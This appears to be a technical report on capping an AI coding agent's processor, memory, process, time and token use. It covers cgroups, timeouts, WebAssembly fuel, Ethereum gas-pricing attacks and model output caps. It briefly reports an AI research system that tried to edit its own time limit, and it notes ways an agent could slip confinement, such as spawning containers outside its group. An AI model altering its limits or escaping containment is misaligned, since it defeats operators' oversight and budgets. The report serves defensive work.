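A program sets the older limits through the setrlimit system call. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, each limit has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which is the highest a process may set its soft value. An ordinary process can lower its hard value but can't raise it again. A process with a particular administrative privilege can, so an operator who relies on these limits must run the service without that privilege.

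Three of the limits matter most for an AI service:

- RLIMIT_CPU limits the seconds of processor time that a process uses. At the soft value the kernel sends the process a signal, which ends it unless its programmer has arranged to catch the signal and carry on. The signal then comes again every second until the hard value, at which point the kernel kills the process.
- RLIMIT_AS limits the range of memory addresses that a process has claimed. A request for more simply fails, and the program has to cope.
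- RLIMIT_NPROC limits how many processes and threads one user may have at a time. It doesn't apply to the root user, and programs in containers often run as root.

Limiting a process's address space is a poor substitute for limiting its memory use. Some programs reserve far more address space than they use, so a 4 GB limit can stop a program that needs only 300 MB of memory. Linux also defines a limit on the physical memory a process occupies, but only some versions of Linux 2.4 enforced it.

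A new process inherits the limits of the process that started it, but its count of processor time starts at zero. An agent's harness usually starts a new process for every command, so RLIMIT_CPU limits the processor time of each command rather than the agent's total. setrlimit also does not limit how many processes the harness starts over time. Address-space limits apply to each process too, so ten processes that may each claim 4 GB may claim 40 GB together.

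The processor-time limit works well against a single runaway program. If one of the service's tests gets stuck in an endless calculation on one core, the half-hour limit would stop it only when the whole repair ends. But if the harness gives each test five minutes of processor time, the kernel kills the stuck test after about five minutes, and the agent has most of the half hour left for another attempt.

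### Control groups

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that Linux meters and limits together. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, describes the current version of the mechanism in the kernel's own reference documentation, which developers have updated since. The groups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them. To confine a service, the software that manages containers takes three steps:

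1. It creates a directory in a special file system, and the kernel makes a new group to match.
2. It writes the limits into files that the kernel has placed in the directory, such as cpu.max and memory.max.
3. It moves the service's first process into the group.

From then on, whenever a member of the group starts a process, the kernel puts the new process in the same group. The operator therefore doesn't have to know whether the service starts helper processes, which helps when nobody has inspected the service.

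A group's measured use includes the use of every group below it. If u(g) is the use of group g, and a is any group above it with limit L(a), then

u(g) ≤ u(a) ≤ L(a).

A child group can have a tighter limit than its parent, but a looser one doesn't give it more resources. If the operator gives the repair a group with 4 GB of memory, and the agent starts five sub-agents on the same machine, each in a child group with its own 4 GB limit, the five still have only 4 GB between them.

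The operator can let the service create and arrange child groups, as long as the service cannot write to the limit files of its own top group. Heo describes a mount option that makes the kernel reject such writes from inside the container. The service then has no ordinary way to change its limits, though it could still do so if it exploited a flaw to take over the kernel.

### Processor time per period

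The file cpu.max holds two numbers, a quota and a period, in microseconds. In each period, the processes in a group may together use processor time up to the quota. Once they have used it, the kernel makes them wait until the next period. The default period is 100,000 microseconds, or a tenth of a second, and the default quota is unlimited.

To give the bug-repair service two cores, the operator writes 200000 100000, which allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds of real time. This quota limits the service to two cores on average but does not confine it to two particular cores. On a machine with eight free cores, a test suite with eight busy threads uses up the quota in 25 milliseconds and is then paused for the remaining 75.

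The quota applies only to processes under the kernel's ordinary scheduler, not to those with real-time priority, so an operator should not let the service obtain that priority. The kernel measures processor time without adjusting for the processor's speed, so the amount of work done in one second of processor time can vary.

### Memory and processes

A program that has used up its processor quota can wait, but one that needs more memory often can't continue without it, so the kernel has two memory thresholds with different consequences.

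When a group's memory use exceeds memory.high, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries hard to reclaim memory from them, for example by discarding copies of files that it can read from disk again. The kernel never kills a process because the group exceeded this threshold, and under extreme conditions memory use may keep rising. Heo recommends memory.high when an outside program watches the group and can give it more memory or end it.

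The hard limit is memory.max. When a group reaches it, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory. If that fails, the kernel's out-of-memory killer chooses a process in the group and ends it. If the operator sets memory.oom.group, the kernel kills the whole group instead, which avoids leaving half a program running. In some circumstances, memory use can temporarily go slightly over memory.max. The limit also doesn't cover swap space, the part of the disk to which the kernel moves memory contents when it runs short. Swap has its own limit, memory.swap.max, which, like memory.max, is unlimited by default.

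The last file, pids.max, limits the number of processes and threads in the group. Once the group reaches the limit, any attempt to start another fails with an error. This limit is necessary because a program that only starts copies of itself is likely to use up the available process IDs before it reaches a memory limit.

pids.max counts only what exists at the moment. A script that runs ten thousand short commands one after another may never have more than three processes alive, and so may never come near a limit of 100.

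### Docker and Kubernetes settings

Few operators write to these files by hand. Docker, which runs containers on one machine, and Kubernetes, which runs them across many, translate their own settings into cgroup limits.

| Resource | Kernel file | Docker option | Kubernetes setting | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | cpu.max | --cpus | CPU limit of the container | Processes wait |
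| Memory | memory.max | --memory | Memory limit of the container | Kernel kills |
| Processes | pids.max | --pids-limit | Limit per pod, set on each machine | New process fails |

In an example from CubePath, a hosting company, a container runs an endless loop that would normally keep a whole core busy. The option `--cpus 0.5` makes Docker set a quota of 50,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, which holds the loop to about 50 per cent of the core.

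By default, a container can use as much of a resource as the kernel's scheduler allows, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. In Kubernetes, an operator can easily set the wrong number because each resource has both a request and a limit. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that the system uses the request to choose a machine with enough room, and that a container may exceed its request if the machine has spare capacity. Only the limit caps the container's use. A processor request also sets the container's share when several containers compete for the processor.

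Kubernetes (2021) calls processor time "compressible" because a container that reaches its limit slows down but keeps running. The first version of cgroups could not throttle memory, so the kernel killed containers that exceeded their memory limit. The second version added throttling through memory.high. Recent versions of Kubernetes also set memory.oom.group for each container, as CloudBolt's *So You Want to Be a Wizard* points out. When one test uses too much memory, the kernel therefore kills every process in its container, including the agent if its harness runs there.

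### From two cores to sixty processor-minutes

The bug-repair service may use two cores for 30 minutes. Half an hour contains 18,000 periods of a tenth of a second, and each allows 0.2 seconds of processor time, so the total is at most

18,000 × 0.2 = 3,600 seconds,

or 60 processor-minutes. The half hour in this calculation comes from a separate limit on elapsed time. Under cpu.max alone the quota returns with every period, and the same group left running for a day could use 48 processor-hours.

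Suppose the operator wants a smaller total, say 20 processor-minutes. Lowering the quota to two-thirds of a core would enforce that total, but every test that could use two cores would take three times as long. RLIMIT_CPU doesn't help because it applies to each process separately, so 50 test runs of 20 minutes each would all be within the limit.

For every cgroup, Linux reports in cpu.stat the total processor time that the group and its descendants have used since the group began. No cgroup file limits that total, but a supervising program outside the group can read it and, when it gets too high, write to cgroup.kill, which makes the kernel kill every process in the group. If the supervisor checks every d seconds and the group may use R cores, the total can exceed the threshold by about R × d seconds of processor time between checks. With two cores and one check per second, that is two seconds.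 The supervisor should therefore act slightly early, for example at 1,195 seconds for a 1,200-second budget, which also leaves a little time to kill the processes.

The supervisor should read the count for a parent group that covers the whole repair, because that total keeps accumulating when the harness replaces a failed container. This works only if the replacement starts on the same machine, since each machine's kernel keeps its own counts.

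### What coding agents use

How large such limits should be depends on how agents behave, which researchers have only recently begun to measure. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 111 software-engineering tasks, using the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a graphics processor in their own machine. They repeated 33 of the tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran on Anthropic's servers. In all 144 runs, the agent worked in a container without resource limits, and the researchers recorded processor and memory use once a second.

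The typical run lasted about eight minutes. The models' reasoning took 40 to 45 per cent of the total time, and work on the local machine the other 55 to 60 per cent. Most of the local time went to preparing the container and the agent, which took 31 to 48 per cent of the total, largely because the container images averaged 3.5 GB. Running tools took only 13 to 24 per cent. Operators could presumably avoid much of the wait by preparing containers in advance.

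The agents used little processor time, averaging 13.2 per cent of one core with Haiku and 7.6 per cent with GLM. Multiplied by the average length of a run, either figure comes to roughly 0.8 processor-minutes. The bug-repair service's ceiling of 60 processor-minutes is a real limit, but it is about 75 times what these runs used, so a repair could go badly wrong for a long time before reaching it.

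Memory limited how many agents could share a machine. The agent program itself steadily used about 185 MB. When it ran tests or installed software, memory use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5 per cent of the time but accounted for 98.5 per cent of the jumps above 300 MB. Memory use depended more on the command than on the tool. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, whereas the largest 5 per cent of test runs added 518 MB or more.

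In the most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library, memory averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. Zheng and colleagues compare this with ratios of about 1.5 for short cloud functions and two to three for typical web services. This exaggerates the difference a little, because it compares an agent's single worst run with ordinary values for the others. But sampling memory once a second can miss the top of a burst that lasts only one or two seconds, so the true peaks may have been higher.

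Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks. The researchers also ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. Three runs of a single task are weak evidence of how much runs vary in general, but Bai and colleagues also found large differences in token use between runs on the same bug. The number of tokens the model wrote had almost no correlation with peak memory (−0.14), because a short reply can start a very large test, so an operator can't estimate memory from token counts.

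In 136 of the 144 runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. Memory from earlier attempts sometimes stayed in use (up to 502 MB), so a limit large enough for the first attempt may be too small for the fifth.

### Three mismatches with existing controls

Zheng and colleagues conclude that existing controls fit agents badly in three respects: granularity, responsiveness and adaptability. Their case is stronger for some of these than for others.

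An operator sets one memory limit for a container, but the measurements show that demand changes with every tool call. The same limit therefore has to cover both a Git command and a test suite.

Responsiveness concerns programs outside the kernel that watch for memory pressure and then adjust limits or kill processes. The researchers say such a program needs tens of milliseconds to react, by which time the burst has passed or the kernel has already intervened. This seems overstated for bursts of one to two seconds. At the fastest growth they recorded, 3 GB per second, memory grows by 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, which an operator could allow for. The argument does hold for the Kubernetes component that resizes containers automatically, since it works over minutes or restarts the container. Neither delay weakens memory.max, which the kernel enforces as programs allocate memory.

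Adaptability concerns controls that set limits from past use and accept killing a program because it can be restarted. These controls suit agents poorly because an agent may take a quite different path on its second attempt, and restarting a large container is slow. The researchers add that a kill destroys the conversation with the model, along with minutes of work. That was true of their set-up, in which Claude Code ran inside the container. It is much less true where the harness and session log run elsewhere, as in the design Anthropic adopted, because the model just receives an error for the failed tool call, although files in the container may still be lost.

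### Wasted memory or killed work

An operator who sets a fixed memory limit has to accept either unused memory or killed programs. In the medical-imaging run, a limit at peak usage leaves about 93 per cent of the memory unused on average, while a limit near average usage kills the run at its first large test. The bug-repair service's 4 GB limit is so close to that run's peak that the run would be killed if the operator's software counts 4 GB as 4,000 MB rather than 4,096 MB.

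A machine with 128 GB can run 32 repairs at a time if the operator reserves 4 GB for each. Cgroup limits don't require this reservation, because the limits of child groups may add up to more than the machine has. Suppose each repair holds 0.2 GB most of the time and needs the full 4 GB for 2 per cent of the time, as in the researchers' more extreme cases. If the operator admits 128 repairs, two or three will be at their peak at a typical moment, and the machine has room for 26 peaks at once. The chance of exceeding 26 is negligible if the peaks are independent, but they won't be if the operator starts a hundred repairs of the same project together and they all reach the test suite in the same minute.

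When memory is overcommitted in this way, each repair is still limited to 4 GB, but that 4 GB is not guaranteed to be available. If the machine runs out of memory, the kernel may kill a repair that has stayed within its own limit.

### Limits for each tool call

The controller that Zheng and colleagues propose, also named AgentCgroup, tries to avoid this choice by slowing agents down before anything has to die. It works in this order:

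1. The agent has a cgroup of its own. A small wrapper around the command shell creates a child group for each command and removes it when the command ends.
2. Before a command, the agent may declare how much memory it expects to need, for example "memory:high" for a test suite. The wrapper turns this into a value of memory.high for the child group.
3. When memory runs short, eBPF programs inside the kernel delay the commands of low-priority agents. If that isn't enough, the controller freezes their processes, which stops them without losing their contents.
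4. If the kernel has to kill a command anyway, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output, giving the peak memory and suggesting a smaller job, so that the agent can try another way.

The agent's declaration is a soft limit, and an agent would lose nothing by always asking for the highest allowance. This does not threaten the budget, because the groups form a tree. Whatever the agent declares, and even if a command bypasses the wrapper, the process stays in the agent's own group and the parent's limit applies to it.

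To test the controller, the researchers replayed recorded memory use at 50 times its original speed. They ran one high-priority session beside two low-priority ones, which together needed about 1,233 MB. With 1,100 MB available and no controller, the kernel killed one of the low-priority sessions. With the controller, all three finished. The controller imposed 239 deliberate delays, and the high-priority session took 2.8 per cent longer. In a second test, with 1,300 MB, the controller cut the high-priority session's delay on the slowest 5 per cent of its memory requests by 29 per cent, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

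The tests replayed three sessions, two of them copies of the same recording, which shows little more than that the kernel mechanism works. Because the sessions were recorded, the agent couldn't declare its needs or respond to an error message, so the tests did not cover the part of the design that depends on its cooperation. The memory hooks were also still awaiting review for inclusion in Linux. Delay helps only when several programs need memory at the same time and some can wait. A single program that needs 5 GB in a group limited to 4 GB will fail however long the kernel delays it.

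### Work on other machines and on accelerators

A cgroup covers processes under one kernel, so it does not measure the computation behind a remote model's replies. In the runs with Haiku, the model's reasoning took at least two-fifths of the time, but almost none of it showed up in the container's figures. The same applies to a remote database or any other service that works on the agent's behalf. On the local machine, the operator must also deny the service access to the software that creates containers, because the service could otherwise request a new container outside its own cgroup.

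Models that run locally usually use an accelerator, such as a graphics processor with its own memory. The cpu.max and memory.max settings do not limit the accelerator's computing time or memory. One remedy is to divide the accelerator, as NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature does by splitting some data-centre graphics processors into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units. A service confined to one part cannot use the others, but as with a cap on cores, its total computing use depends on how long it keeps the part.

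Linux itself has begun to meter accelerator memory. Ripard (2025) submitted a cgroup controller for device memory, named dmem, with support in Intel's xe graphics driver. Linus Torvalds merged it the same month, in time for Linux 6.14, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst*. An administrator can now cap a cgroup's use of each region of device memory if the device's driver reports its allocations to the controller. The controller does not count computing time on the device.

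The design of dmem was still changing in mid-2026. It had only hard limits, so a program's request for device memory fails at once when the group reaches its cap, which can disrupt AI workloads (dri-devel, 2026). A proposal on dri-devel, the graphics developers' mailing list, would add a threshold like memory.high, above which the kernel slows the program down. Chanudet (2026), in *cgroup/dmem*, proposed an option to count device memory against the group's ordinary memory limit as well.

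Deciding which program to charge for memory is harder. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, describe a case where the kernel moves one program's data from the graphics card to main memory because a second program needs the space. The first program's main-memory use then rises through no action of its own, possibly when it has no main-memory allowance left. The slides list this as an open question.

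### Gaps in the kernel's accounts

Heo writes that the kernel tracks all major kinds of memory use but that the tracking is "not completely water-tight". Researchers have also found that the kernel does some work, and keeps some shared objects, without charging them to the container that causes them. The usage recorded in cpu.stat or memory.current can therefore stay under the limit while the service's actual use exceeds it.

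For a bug-repair service that makes mistakes but isn't hostile, the resource use that goes uncounted is probably small compared with a margin of 75 times typical use. An operator who expects hostile code can give each service a virtual machine with a fixed share of the hardware, so that most of the kernel work the service causes happens within that share. The operator can also use one of the few kernels designed to account for all resource use.

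## Timeouts, deadlines and instruction metering

A control group can limit the bug-repair service to two cores, but this caps total CPU time only if the work ends on time. Many programs enforce a time limit with only a timeout, the point at which the caller stops waiting for an answer. This doesn't terminate the work, which may continue long afterward or never stop.

### A tool call that outlives its client

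Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for requests between an agent's software and the separate programs, called MCP servers, that run the tools. In mid-2026 a user of the coding tool Cursor complained in the forum thread *Agent acp* that MCP calls from Cursor's command-line agent failed if they took longer than about 60 seconds. A reply confirmed that the limit was a fixed default. Users couldn't change it, and progress messages from the tool didn't extend it.

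In *Configurable Timeout for MCP Client Tool and MCP Server Trigger Nodes*, a user of n8n, a program for automating workflows, describes a server workflow that may need 15 minutes or more. The client fails after one minute, but the workflow keeps running and eventually produces a result.

The server may have started processes of its own, and these can also outlast the task. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes such a case in OpenAI's Codex. Each sub-agent started new copies of the configured MCP servers. When the sub-agent finished, Codex ended its shell processes but left the MCP servers running and holding memory.

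Both faults could easily occur together in the bug-repair service. Say the agent asks an MCP server to run a test suite that needs 15 minutes on two cores:

1. The server starts a test runner, which starts two worker processes.
2. After 60 seconds the client's timer runs out. The client drops the request and gives the model an error message.
3. The server receives no instruction to stop, so the test runner and its workers carry on.
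4. After 15 minutes the server has a result and no client to send it to.

The client logged a failed call that lasted one minute. Since then the machine has kept two cores busy for 14 minutes, using 28 of the 60 processor-minutes the operator allowed for the whole repair. Killing the server process alone might not have prevented this, because when a process dies, Linux normally gives its children a new parent and lets them keep running.

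### Deadlines along a chain of calls

A chain of service calls needs a time limit that covers the whole chain. *Distributed Deadline Propagation in Microservices*, an unsigned article, describes a chain without one. A gateway allows 8 seconds for a request, and services A, B and C each allow 5 seconds for the next service in the chain. If each service makes its call just before its own caller times out, C can still be waiting for D almost 23 seconds after the start. Each limit is reasonable for a single call, but together they don't enforce the gateway's 8 seconds.

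gRPC, a widely used system with which one program calls a function in another over a network, can pass a single deadline down the chain. gRPC's *Deadlines* distinguishes a timeout, which is a duration, from a deadline, which is a point in time. In its example, a client asks for a user's profile at 13:00:00 and sets a deadline two seconds later. The first server works for half a second and then needs data from a billing server, so it sends its request with 1.5 seconds left. gRPC sends the remaining duration because the clocks on the two machines may disagree.

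If every call in a chain gets only the time that remains before a shared deadline, adding calls does not extend the total time allowed. But gRPC sets no deadline by default, so a client that omits one may wait forever. Some versions of gRPC pass deadlines to later calls only if the programmer enables this. A shared deadline limits elapsed time but not total work, since a server with 1.5 seconds left can still start 50 calls at once.

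When the deadline passes, the client gets an error and gRPC marks the call as cancelled at the server. The server's own code must stop anything it started. According to Microsoft's documentation for its version of gRPC, the network request ends at once, but the server's function runs until it completes unless the programmer has passed the cancellation signal to the operations inside it. Gerrit, a system for reviewing code, checks its deadlines only at set points in a program. According to its documentation, administrators should not expect a deadline to forcibly stop a request or to limit resource use precisely. Gerrit also lets a client override the server's deadline by sending its own.

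This kind of cancellation works well in programs whose developers have written and tested the checks. An operator can't assume that a service nobody has inspected contains them.

### The grace period and the forced kill

Supervising software on Linux therefore usually asks first and then uses force:

1. It sends the program a termination signal (SIGTERM), which the program can catch and use to save its work.
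2. It waits for a grace period, by default 10 seconds in Docker and 30 in Kubernetes.
3. It sends a kill signal (SIGKILL), which no ordinary program can catch or ignore.

A program can do any work during the grace period, so the budget has to include that time. To end a repair at minute 30 with 30 seconds of grace, the supervisor must send the first signal at 29 minutes 30 seconds. On two cores, the program can use one processor-minute in those last 30 seconds.

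The kill should cover the whole control group. An orphaned worker process remains in its group, so writing to cgroup.kill reaches it even if nobody knows it exists. A process waiting for a disk operation inside the kernel may still not die until the operation returns.

The timer and the mechanism that kills the process must both be outside the service. A program stuck in a calculation may never reach the line that checks its own timer, and a service that can edit its time limit may do so, as Sakana AI's research system tried to. The kernel can kill a process without running any more of its code. Kubernetes restarts dead containers by default, so the supervisor must also signal to Kubernetes that the task is over. The operator can then guarantee that the repair will stop on this machine by minute 30, but not that it will be complete.

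### What a stop leaves behind

The execution environment can kill a process between any two instructions. If the agent was saving a file, the old version may be gone and the new one only partly written. Programs can avoid this by writing the new version under a temporary name and then renaming it to replace the old one, which the file system does in a single step. A killed Git command may leave a lock file that makes the next Git command fail. Anything held only in memory is lost, such as the results of tests the agent ran but didn't record.

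An operator can repair most damage inside the sandbox by discarding its files and starting from a clean copy, but this doesn't undo effects outside it. *Distributed Deadline Propagation in Microservices* mentions stock that stays reserved for an expired shopping cart and a hold on a customer's money that outlasts the cancelled order. The bug-repair service might have posted a comment on the client's bug tracker, which can be deleted, but someone may already have read it. If the service has rented a cloud machine for a large test, that machine can keep incurring charges after every local process has ended.

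After a timeout, the caller may not know which actions took place. In gRPC, the client and server decide independently whether a call succeeded. The server can finish the work and send its reply, but the client can still record a failure because the reply arrived after the deadline. An agent whose payment request times out therefore needs to check whether the payment went through before trying again.

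### Fuel and epochs in WebAssembly

Clock time is also an inconsistent measure of work, because the same program gets further in a second on an idle machine than on a busy one. Instruction metering counts the program's own steps instead. It is common in WebAssembly, a portable format for programs that run inside another program, called the host. A WebAssembly runtime can insert checks as it translates the guest program into machine code, and the guest can't remove them. *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes the two kinds of check offered by Wasmtime, an open-source runtime.

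The first is fuel, a number of units that the host gives the guest. Most instructions use one unit, and Wasmtime interrupts the guest when none are left. If a program is otherwise deterministic, it always stops at the same place when given the same fuel. In Wasmtime's example, the host computes larger and larger Fibonacci numbers until one calculation runs out of fuel. The host resets the fuel to 10,000 units after each calculation, so the limit applies per call. To enforce a cumulative budget, it would have to carry the remaining fuel over to the next calculation.

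The second is epoch interruption, in which the host advances a counter at intervals, for example once a second from a separate thread. Chris Fallin, the Wasmtime developer who proposed it, explained that it has less overhead than fuel because the compiled program only has to read the counter and compare it with a limit (cfallin, 2022). The program does this at the start of each function and each time a loop repeats. These checks are enough because a program can't run forever without repeating a loop or calling a function.

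| | Fuel | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| What advances the meter | The guest's instructions | The host, usually on a timer |
| Documented cost | Slower than epochs, no figure given | About a 10 per cent slowdown |
| Stopping point | The same on every run | Varies between runs |
| Suited to | Charges and repeatable results | Ending runaway programs cheaply |

A program given one epoch to run may stop at different points on different runs, or may finish. Fallin (2024) warned another developer against charging customers by epochs, partly because other programs on the machine use some of that time. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends fuel where results must be repeatable.

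With either mechanism, the host can choose whether an interruption traps, which ends the program for good, or yields, which pauses it and lets the host decide whether to resume it. An operator could use a yield to check the whole task's total usage before allowing more.

Neither meter properly covers work the host does for the guest. If the guest calls a host function that searches a large database, the call uses about one unit of fuel unless the host deducts more, and the guest reaches no epoch check until the function returns. A guest waiting for a network reply uses no fuel. An operator who runs generated code in Wasmtime therefore still needs a supervisor outside the runtime, and has to decide how much fuel to deduct for each host function.

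Fuel has a cruder problem with prices too. It charges nearly every instruction the same, although some take much longer than others.

### How Ethereum charges for computation

No price list for computation has been tested more thoroughly than that of Ethereum, a public blockchain on which anyone can run programs, called smart contracts, and anyone with a suitable computer can help check the results. All the participating computers, or nodes, have to execute these programs, so an endless loop would hold up everyone. To protect against this, Ethereum measures computation in a unit called gas, and the protocol fixes how much each operation uses.

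Perez and Livshits (2020), in *Broken Metre*, work through a program that multiplies two by three and stores the result. It puts three numbers on the stack at 3 gas each, multiplies for 5 gas and writes to an empty storage slot for 20,000. With the fixed charge of 21,000 gas for any transaction, the total comes to

21,000 + 3 × 3 + 5 + 20,000 = 41,014 gas.

The sender of a transaction must set a gas limit and pay for all of it before execution begins. If the program finishes with gas left, the sender gets a refund for the rest. If the gas runs out, the nodes undo every change the program made, but the sender loses all the gas allotted to the part that failed (Heimbach and Babel, 2026, *EVM Workloads in the Wild*). Undoing the changes avoids the half-written files that killing a process can leave on an ordinary machine. This works because a contract can only change records that the nodes themselves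 keep, and it would not work for outside effects such as a sent e-mail.

One contract can call another, and the gas for such a sub-call comes out of the caller's remaining gas. Since a change to the rules that Buterin (2016) specified in *EIP-150*, a caller with N units left can pass on at most

N − ⌊N/64⌋.

A contract with 64,000 gas can give 63,000 to a sub-call and keep 1,000 to handle a failure. After d nested calls, at most about (63/64)ᵈ of the original gas is left. Buterin calculated that this limits nesting to roughly 340 levels in practice. The combined gas use of all a contract's sub-calls can't exceed the transaction's limit.

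Transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block has its own gas limit, which caps the total gas used by all its transactions. A new block arrives about every 12 seconds with a fresh limit, so over a longer period the block limit acts as a rate limit. The amount of gas a single sender can use over many blocks depends on how much that sender can pay.

### The attacks of 2016

The block limit is there to bound the time a node needs to process a block. Suppose that operation k costs gₖ gas and really takes tₖ seconds, and that a block contains nₖ of them. If the block limit is G, the processing time is

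Σ nₖtₖ = Σ nₖgₖ × (tₖ/gₖ) ≤ G × max(tₖ/gₖ).

The time bound depends on the operation that takes longest per unit charged, because an attacker can fill the block with that operation even if every other operation is metered accurately.

In September 2016 an attacker did this with EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of a contract's code. It cost 20 gas but made nodes search their disks. When Perez and Livshits replayed the attacker's transactions, each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. During the attack, the network produced blocks at less than half its normal rate.

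A second attack used SUICIDE, an operation that deletes a contract and sends its remaining money to another account. The operation cost nothing, even when it had to create that account. Because gₖ was zero, the right-hand side of the inequality was infinite. The attacker cheaply created so many accounts that nodes began to run short of memory.

The Ethereum Foundation (2016), which supports Ethereum's development, recommended cutting the block limit to 500,000 gas as a stopgap. This lowers G and so reduces the harm from a wrong price, but it also reduces capacity for legitimate users. *EIP-150* then raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 gas, of reading an account's balance from 20 to 400, and of deleting a contract from nothing to 5,000, plus 25,000 if the deletion created an account. A further upgrade was to remove the empty accounts left by the attacks.

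Raising the price of a call from 40 gas to 700 would also have made calls fail in many existing contracts, which calculated how much gas to pass on by subtracting 40 from what they had left. Buterin's rule therefore makes Ethereum pass on the largest permitted amount when a contract specifies more than that.

### *Broken Metre*

Perez and Livshits examined whether the corrected prices were right. They measured individual operations and found that division used the same amount of gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. Across whole transactions after the 2016 changes, gas had a correlation of 0.91 with storage use but only 0.51 with processor time. They call the relation between gas and resources such as processor time and memory very weak, which seems too strong because the correlation with memory was 0.76. For security, the worst case matters more than the average relation.

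The researchers searched for bad cases with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and altered programs and favoured those that used the least gas per second. An average transaction on their test machine used about 20 million gas a second. By the 243rd generation, the algorithm had produced programs that used only about 107,000. A block of these programs used 9.9 million gas, within the limit of 10 million, but took about 93 seconds to process, while a new block arrived every 13 seconds.

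The slow programs relied heavily on the balance look-up, which was evidently still underpriced after its twentyfold price increase. Perez and Livshits estimated that an attacker could have made nodes on ordinary hardware fall behind by spending about 74 cents a block. They couldn't say how many nodes this would have affected, because little was known about the hardware people used.

They reported the problem in October 2019 and received a reward of $5,000. The fix they tested reads storage faster without changing the gas charged for instructions, so it lowers tₖ in the inequality instead of raising gₖ. It cut the time that Geth, the most widely used Ethereum program, needed to process 10 million gas of malicious transactions from 75.6 seconds to 3.3 seconds.

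Both in 2016 and in the *Broken Metre* experiments, nodes counted gas correctly and no transaction exceeded its gas limit, but the count no longer reflected the use of the resource that the limit was supposed to protect.

### Repricing since 2020

Prices can become outdated as the system grows. Ethereum's stored records get larger every year, which slows lookups, and Swende (2019) proposed higher prices for this reason in *EIP-1884*. Buterin and Swende (2020) concluded in *EIP-2929* that the 2016 increases had been too small. Their change, which took effect in 2021, raised the charge for a transaction's first access to an account to 2,600 gas. Repeated access costs 100 because the node already has the data at hand.

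Buterin and Swende estimated that the change would reduce the worst processing time from 20–80 seconds to 7–27 seconds. That estimate is shaky because the 20–80 second figure comes from Perez and Livshits' replay of the 2016 attack, when the look-up still cost 20 gas instead of 700.

In December 2025, Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade raised the gas charge for ModExp, a cryptographic operation whose charge had been too low, and limited the size of its inputs. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2025), the upgrade also capped each transaction at 16,777,216 gas. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) note in *EIP-7825* that a single transaction could previously use all of a block's gas.

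Heimbach and Babel also found that the mix of work keeps changing. When Ethereum doubled its block limit during 2025, use shifted towards computation even though prices stayed the same. They also criticise charging only once for data that every node must store indefinitely. In 2025, Ethereum's records grew by 30 GB, while those of Base, a faster network built on top of it, grew by 435 GB. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, concludes that designers should treat gas prices as empirical parameters and keep comparing them with measured use.

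The operator of an AI service can follow this advice fairly easily, since changing a price in a private gateway needs nobody else's consent. On Ethereum, thousands of existing contracts may depend on the old prices. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will raise the price of creating and reading records and meter their creation separately from other work. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports a replay of past transactions under the new prices. Most had the same result, and many of the failures needed only a higher gas limit, but some contracts failed even with a much higher one.

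Developers cancelled a test planned for October 2026 after a security firm raised this problem. One developer estimated that the upgrade could affect about 15,000 contracts (CryptoPotato, *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*). In late November they agreed to keep the new price for creating records and to activate the upgrade on a public test network on 15 December (The Block, *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15*, 2026). They had not set a date for the main network.

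## Caps on tokens and calls, and why they do not bound the total

The most common limit on a language model covers only one request, unlike the gas limit on an Ethereum transaction, which covers every contract the transaction calls. The caller sends a maximum token count with the request, and the model server ends the reply once the model has generated that many tokens. The bug-repair service's limit of 1,000 output tokens per call is of this kind, and by itself it would let a repair use many millions of tokens.

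### How a model server enforces the cap

A language model generates text one token at a time, so the server that runs it can count as it goes:

1. The model reads the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. The server chooses one, adds it to the text and adds one to its count.
3. The server stops if the token marks the end of the reply or if the count has reached the cap. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

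The server makes the comparison in step 3 after every token, so the reply can't exceed the cap. The model is not involved in the comparison, and nothing it writes can change the cap. This is about as good a hard limit on a single reply as an operator could want.

A reply may reach its token cap halfway through a tool request. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the server marks such a reply "incomplete" and gives the cap as the reason. The harness has to check for this status, or it may run half a command or treat a fragment as the final message.

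### Hidden reasoning and the cap

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Vendors bill this text as output, though they may not show it to the caller. In *Token Budgets*, a study of agents that overspent, Khan (2026) claims that the output cap does not cover this reasoning, and gives models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as examples. If that were so, an operator could set a cap and still pay for unlimited output.

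OpenAI's and Anthropic's current documentation contradicts the claim. OpenAI describes its cap, max_output_tokens, as a limit on reasoning and final output together. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* defines the equivalent, max_tokens, as a hard cap on "thinking and response text combined" for one request. Anthropic's *Migration guide* gives the same rule for Claude Opus 5 and adds that customers pay for thinking even when they don't receive its text.

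Two user reports suggest that thinking also counts towards the output cap in Google's Gemini models. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted the usage record of a Gemini 2.5 Pro request that produced 65,535 thinking tokens and no answer. Another user writes in *Gemini-3-flash-preview* that thinking and the answer share the output cap. Whether thinking counts towards the cap in DeepSeek's models is still unclear.

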